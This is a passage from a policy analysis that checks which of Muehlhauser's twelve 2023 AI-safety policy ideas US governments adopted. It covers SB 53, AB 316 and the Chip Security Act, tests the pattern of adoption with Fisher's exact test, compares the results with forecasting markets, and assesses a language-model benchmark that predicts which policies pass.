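Muehlhauser's liability proposal gets a more favourable verdict than the Future of Life Institute's because he asked only for clearer liability, including for harm from models that take actions. California's AB 316 settles one such question by stopping companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. "Weakened" is still a generous verdict, because the law is far from the new framework he wanted.

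On information security, he asked for "extra-stringent" protection against hackers, intruders and untrustworthy staff, starting during a model's training. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models' weights and to follow that description. It sets no minimum, so a company could comply with security that a determined foreign intelligence service would get through. RAND judged the highest standard impossible for now, which gave legislators some reason not to require it, but they could have required a lower standard that companies can already meet.

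Research funding fits the four verdicts poorly because it imposes no duty on anyone. If a government programme counts as adoption, idea 8 easily qualifies. Muehlhauser wrote that even the broadest funding for defensive security would help, and the federal government had paid for such research long before 2023. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

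He wanted funding for alignment research (on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and interpretability research (on how models work inside) to go only to narrowly chosen topics, warning that loosely specified grants could improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. The National Science Foundation has funded work on safe machine learning, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, and Trump's AI Action Plan called for a programme on interpretability and control. Both are broader than what he proposed.

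Muehlhauser thought companies would cooperate more on safety if antitrust law clearly allowed it, although the exemption would have to be narrow to keep them from fixing prices or dividing markets. The exemption would have required nothing of developers and reduced their legal risk, yet it was not adopted. That is hard to explain if developers' consent decides which proposals pass. Green-Lowe's explanation, that nobody had drafted the text, fits better.

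### Chips that report where they are

The verdict on idea 2 is the most likely to change soon. Muehlhauser wanted advanced chips to have security features that could check compliance with export controls, monitor activity without exposing trade secrets, limit how a chip is used, or even shut it down remotely. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this idea more than any other on the list. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, he called it a plan for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and hoped the country would rise up against such ideas.

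Congress took up only the part about export controls. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect smuggling of advanced chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports it as part of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party, whereas Muehlhauser came to the idea because he worried about catastrophe.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because the network may be busy.

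Successive drafts moved away from requiring this. A version from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required chips to have a mechanism that permits location verification before they could be exported. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would also accept periodic inspections of the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, and that visits should be random, as in nuclear inspections. The amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June begins with a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to build them in.

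In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. But his account is easier to believe because in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

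By July 2026 senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the three measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed before the measures could be added.

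Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the recent momentum to a scandal at Nvidia and the hearings that followed. These events may have sped up the bills, but senators had already planned months earlier to include them.

A proposal included in the defence bill may still not become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed its version of the previous year's bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before those in countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped during the negotiations.

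For now, idea 2 only just counts as "practised". On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign customers that rent out AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for US government audits. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the verdict becomes "weakened", because the law would cover the location of exported chips but not limits on use or remote shutdown. Idea 3 could arguably become "weakened" too, because the government would be able to track exported chips but not those installed in the US, and nobody would need a licence to assemble a large cluster.

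### What the successful ideas have in common

Four features could plausibly separate the six ideas that governments adopted, at least in weakened form, from the other six. The coding follows the wording of 2023 and not the bills that came later:

- **Permission.** The idea would make training, exporting or running a model depend on someone's approval, or create a means of stopping it. Ideas 6 and 10 mainly require disclosure, and the rest require neither.
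- **Existing practice.** A leading developer already did something close to it in April 2023. OpenAI, for example, had let ARC Evals test GPT-4.
- **New agency.** Officials would have to decide individual cases that no existing agency handled.
- **National security.** Muehlhauser's text justifies the idea by the spread of dangerous models or by export controls.

| Feature | Ideas with it | Adopted or weakened, with the feature | Adopted or weakened, without it | p-value |
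|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 7 | 0.015 |
| Existing practice | 5, 6, 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.18 |
| New agency | 3, 4 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.45 |
| National security | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.57 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. A p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the feature had nothing to do with success. For permission, the calculation starts with the number of ways to pick five ideas out of twelve:

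12! ÷ (5! × 7!) = 792

If permission were irrelevant, each of these 792 sets of five would be equally likely to be the permission ideas. Six ideas failed to become binding, and there are six ways to pick five of them. The chance that all five permission ideas would be failures is therefore 6 ÷ 792, or about 0.008. The opposite result, in which all five succeeded, would have been just as surprising and can also happen in six ways. Counting both gives:

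p = (6 + 6) ÷ 792 = 0.015

Permission looks like a strong predictor because its p-value is below 0.05, which researchers often treat as notable. This result also fits the state bills, in which legislators or governors removed most provisions that would have taken decisions away from developers.

The result depends heavily on single verdicts, however. Suppose that Congress passes the Chip Security Act and idea 2 becomes "weakened". Seven ideas would then have succeeded, one of them a permission idea. Of the 792 possible sets, 35 contain exactly one success, one contains none, and 21 contain only successes. All of these are at least as unlikely as the new result:

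p = (35 + 1 + 21) ÷ 792 = 0.072

If idea 3 changed as well, the value would rise to 0.22. A vote in Congress this month could turn an apparently strong pattern into one that would appear by chance about a fifth of the time.

The coding is also open to dispute, and anyone who does it now already knows the outcomes. Idea 2 counts as a permission idea because Muehlhauser mentioned limits on use and remote shutdown. Someone who thought its main purpose was to give the government information would code it differently, and the p-value would then be 0.061, with the verdicts unchanged. Testing four features also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The usual crude correction, multiplying the lowest p-value by four, gives 0.06.

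The twelve ideas are not independent either. Half of the successes (ideas 5, 6 and 10) depend largely on SB 53, a single law that one governor signed. Counting those three as one success raises the p-value to 0.048. Leaving out the two funding ideas instead also gives 0.048, and doing both gives 0.11.

None of these changes reverses the pattern, and permission remains the best of the four predictors. The evidence only modestly favours the view that governments avoid taking decisions away from developers. The list cannot show whether expert support matters, because all twelve proposals had it.

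Although the result for national security was weak, security arguments have taken chip tracking, which Cowen hoped would "die stillborn", further than any other permission idea on the list. They did not get export controls on models or licences for clusters into lasting law. They seem to work best when a rule applies mainly to foreigners, because American developers then have less to lose.

### What forecasters expected

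A reader of the list set up a market for each of the twelve ideas on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Each asks whether the United States will adopt the idea by 2028. In April 2026, traders put seven of them at these odds:

| Idea | Odds by 2028 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 88% | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | 83% | Adopted |
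| Testing and evaluation | 82% | Weakened |
| Export controls on models | 77% | Not adopted |
| Licence to develop | 44% | Not adopted |
| Antitrust safe harbour | 41% | Not adopted |
| Liability | 39% | Weakened |

The traders' ranking fits the record fairly well. When each of the four ideas that became at least partly binding is paired with each of the three that did not, traders rated the successful idea higher in nine of the 12 pairs. They were too pessimistic about liability, at least if AB 316 counts. But these odds date from about seven months after SB 53 became law, so traders could already see much of the outcome for several ideas.

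On Manifold, *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* had only 22 traders and *Will the US implement AI incident reporting requirements by 2028?* had only 11, so one confident person can move the price. The rules also don't make clear whether a state law would count as "the US" having a policy.

That ambiguity may explain why Manifold's forecast differs so much from that of Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts without betting. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Six months later, Manifold's traders gave testing requirements an 82% chance, despite an earlier deadline. The Metaculus figure is probably the better guide to federal action, because its question specifies what would count.

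Metaculus forecasters had a clearer success in Europe, but not a very informative one. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* in October 2023, when negotiators were still arguing about rules for general-purpose models. The 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and the site resolved the question as "yes" in July 2024. The Act was final by then, so the closing figure is not evidence of foresight.

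### A simulated test on 48 decisions

In a larger test, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 48 real AI-governance decisions from 2023 to 2025. The test, described in an appendix to *GPS-BENCH*, used an earlier version of their benchmark for predicting which policies governments adopt. The model received a neutral description of each decision, without names or hints about the outcome. It then played politicians, companies, the public and others, and estimated the chance of adoption.

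The model got 37 of the 48 right, or 77%. Its accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear and 66% on the harder cases. It gave a 35% chance to a bill closely resembling SB 1047, which failed. Many of its mistakes were on surprising laws that were the first of their kind, such as an anti-discrimination law that it also put at 35%. The scoring was lenient when a decision was still pending or had only partly succeeded, because any estimate between 25% and 75% then counted as correct.

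Le and colleagues conclude from this work that adoption follows what the public concretely worries about, "not what experts rank most important". They support the claim with eleven measures, each coded for public concern and cost to industry. Governments adopted all three measures coded as high concern and low cost: rules on election deepfakes, AI voices in robocalls and non-consensual AI imagery. Four of the five high-cost measures failed, including a frontier licence combined with liability. The fifth, the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models, was adopted.

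The eleven cases can't separate the effect of public concern from that of industry cost, because all three high-concern measures were also cheap for industry. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.18 for high concern and 0.08 for high cost, so cost predicts the outcomes slightly better. Le and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits the results no better than the view that developers' acceptance matters. They did not code how experts ranked the measures, so they can't conclude from their data that expert opinion made no difference. Their conclusion does suggest a reason why Muehlhauser's ideas had difficulty getting adopted, since none of the twelve is about deepfakes or scams.

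A more basic problem is that the language model's training data may have included the outcomes. Removing a bill's name does not help much if the description still matches a famous case in that data. In a separate check, Le and colleagues asked three models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right, and an older OpenAI model got four right even though its training data supposedly ended in September 2021.

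Le and colleagues tried to rule out memory in two other ways. The model gave the expected answer for all eight invented policies set in fictional places. It also changed its prediction in all five real cases where they reversed the incentives. For instance, it gave the vetoed frontier bill an 82% chance if the vote came a week after a catastrophic AI attack. These checks suggest that the model was reasoning about incentives and not only remembering. They don't establish that governments behave the same way, because Le and colleagues decided what the right answers should be. The alarms of 2026 fell well short of a catastrophic attack, so they don't test the 82% prediction.

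Le and colleagues say their newer benchmark has replaced the 48-case test, whose results they do not present as current. On the newer benchmark, a simple statistical rule that used only the jurisdiction where a measure was proposed predicted passage with a balanced accuracy of 0.86. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A language model scored 0.80 when given information about the bill alone and 0.89 when also given the events that led up to it. Events therefore seem to help with prediction, but much of the apparent skill could come from the fact that some legislatures pass a far larger share of their bills than others.

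A fair test needs predictions made before anyone knows the result. Failures are scarce in recent data because a bill can pass at any time but officially fails only when its legislature adjourns. Le and colleagues have recorded 68 dated predictions on pending measures, which they can score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
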